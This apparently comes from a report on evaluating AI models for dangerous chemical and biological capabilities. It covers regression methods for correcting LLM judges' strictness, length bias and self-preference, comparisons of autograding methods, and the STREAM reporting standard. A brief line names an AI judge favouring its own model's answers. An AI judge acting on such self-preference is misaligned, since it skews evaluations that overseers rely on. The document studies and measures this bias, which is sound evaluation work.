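The corrections so far treat the judge's errors as one or two fixed rates. But a judge may be stricter than people and also favour long answers and those of one model. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, estimates such effects and the difference between the target models in one regression.

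In the paper's running example, a fictional researcher called Florence wants to know which of two models answers open-ended questions better. Both models answer 50 questions, and Florence and a judge each grade all 100 answers from 1 to 10. One question asks which part statisticians decided to reinforce on Second World War aircraft. An answer that only mentions the areas with the fewest bullet holes might get a 3. An answer that also explains that aircraft hit in those areas often didn't return might get a 9 or 10.

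The regression assumes that each score reflects a value on a hidden, continuous scale,

φ = β₀ + β₁G + β₂M,

where G is +1 for the judge and −1 for Florence, and M is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. On this scale, 2β₁ is therefore how much more generous the judge is than Florence, and 2β₂ is how much better model A is than model B. A set of cut-offs, c₁ to c₉, turns the scale into the ten scores:

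P(score ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + e^(φ − cⱼ)).

Suppose β₀ = 0, β₁ = −0.5, β₂ = 0.3 and the cut-off between 5 and 6 is 0. The probability of a score of at least 6 is then:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 69% | 55% |
| Judge | 45% | 31% |

The judge is much stricter than Florence, but both put model A 14 points ahead of model B, so the judge's strictness doesn't affect the comparison. It would matter if Florence graded only model B and the judge graded only model A, because model B would then seem better.

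The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each effect, narrows that range as data come in, and reports the range instead of a single number. In the paper's version of the example, the judge graded more strictly than Florence and model A did better than model B. The 95% range for each difference excluded zero.

Adding terms to the regression lets it estimate other biases. A term for each combination of judge and model can reveal self-preference, and a term for the difference in length can reveal length bias. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the approach also works for pass/fail verdicts and for counts of mistakes.

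The regression can also show why graders disagree. In another example, the graders' agreement was below zero on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness, agreement rose substantially. Most of the disagreement therefore came from constant differences in strictness, as when one grader gives three answers 8, 6 and 4 and another gives them 5, 3 and 1. An evaluator can correct such differences, but not random disagreement.

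All the data in the paper are simulated, so the examples show how the method works but not how biased real judges are. The regression also detects only the biases that someone has included in it, and it misses any that Florence shares with the judge.

### Judges in biology and chemistry

Detailed rubrics are common in tests of dangerous scientific knowledge, but they take a lot of work to get right. In AISI's long-form tasks, such as the petunia plans, the judge's scores correlated strongly with the experts' only after several rounds of changes to the rubric and prompt. Pencharz and colleagues say that little of this work carries over to a new task.

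The disagreement over how to describe the vector shows what a round of changes involves. If the experts think a plan can work without naming the vector, AISI can drop that requirement. If they think the name is essential, AISI can state in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong. Even after such changes, the judge sometimes gave plans credit for information they didn't contain, and it couldn't check facts.

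For each task, AISI randomly picks five of the plans the judge called feasible and has two experts grade them. This check can reveal a serious problem, as it did with the petunias, but it can't show that a judge is reliable. Even if the experts confirmed all five plans, up to 45% of the accepted plans could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, has published two reports on judges of this kind. In the first, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a judge to grade 11 models' instructions for common laboratory techniques. Preliminary checks suggested that the judge applied the rubrics as well as human experts did, but the researchers say that firm conclusions require a more rigorous study.

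The second report, by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compares five grading methods:

- **Single rubric.** The judge receives the whole rubric in one call and gives a score.
- **Metaprompting.** A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items.** The judge checks each item in a separate call, and the results are added up.
- **Criteria decomposition.** A model breaks the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm sets their weights using synthetic examples.
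- **Prompt optimisation.** A program called DSPy searches for the prompt with the lowest error on synthetic examples.

The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 as the judge, except in the last row, which shows weaker judges (GPT-4.1 nano and two versions of the open model Prometheus). The error is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', as a share of the scale.

| Method | School essays | Harmful requests | Biology questions | Ordering DNA |
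|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| Single rubric, weaker judge | 28.6% | 34.6% | – | 12.9% |

The report's headline result is that the single rubric reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this reduction shows the benefit of a better judge rather than a better method. The range comes from comparing GPT-4.1 with the weaker judges on ordering DNA (3.8% versus 12.9%) and harmful requests (9.8% versus 34.6%), and all of these judges used the single rubric.

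The single rubric was still the best method, or close to the best, on all four tests with GPT-4.1. Gunjal and colleagues also found that an overall rating worked somewhat better than separate checks. However, the list of items can help a weaker judge. On the biology questions, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

Dev and colleagues think that prompt optimisation may have overfitted to the synthetic examples. On the DNA task, four judges had the same error of 18.8% with their optimised prompts, which suggests that they were giving nearly every transcript the same score.

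GPT-4.1 graded the essays better than three administrative assistants and the biology questions about as well as three research assistants, at less than a thousandth of the cost. It could plausibly replace non-expert graders, but tests of dangerous abilities usually need experts. The biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a weak model, and the judge's error could be larger on a stronger model's more convincing mistakes. An average error also combines leniency and strictness, so it doesn't show how often the judge would pass a plan that can't work.

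### What an elicitation report should disclose

Readers can't assess any of this unless the evaluators publish enough about the judge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, AI companies and other organisations, has 28 criteria, and a report can meet each one fully, partly or not at all.

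Three of the criteria concern judges. For full credit, a report must name the judge model and describe any changes to it. It must describe the rubric, include an example of the prompt, and state whether and how the final scores combine several gradings by the judge. It must also state whether anyone compared the judge with people or with another judge, and how well they agreed.

The standard's criteria for elicitation cover the exact version of the target model, the active safeguards, the techniques used, the number of runs, the uncertainty of the results, and the scores that would show that a model has or lacks the ability. In one example, the evaluators decide in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence against expert-level ability, because science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score would require further tests.

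The requirement on agreement is too weak for elicitation. In the standard's example of a good response, the judge's scores have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with those of three experts, based on 192 of 1,920 answers. Rank correlation can't reveal leniency, because a judge that scored every answer two points too high could still have a perfect correlation. Reporting the judge's detection rate and false success rate would be more informative, along with the number of human labels used to estimate each.

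McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for benchmarks, where the set of questions is fixed. AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments deals with the elicitation itself. When a proposer searches for an ability and a judge decides what counts as a success, a report should also state:

- how many attempts the proposer made, how many the judge passed and why the search stopped;
- how many accepted and rejected attempts people labelled, how they chose them and how many successes they found in each group;
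- whether the judge's error rates come from the search's own answers or from ordinary ones;
- whether the winning attempt succeeded again on fresh tasks with a different grader;
- what the winning prompt contained, so that readers can check whether it gave away the answer.

For the search with 2,000 attempts, the second item would be one sentence: "People found 18 successes among all 117 accepted attempts and none among 400 randomly chosen rejected ones." A reader could calculate the range of 0.9% to 1.6% from that sentence, but not from a statement that the judge "agreed well with experts".

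Publishing the winning prompt may be dangerous if it reveals how to get help with a weapon. STREAM allows developers to give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. In an elicitation report, the statement could confirm that the prompt didn't contain the solution and that experts had checked the answer.
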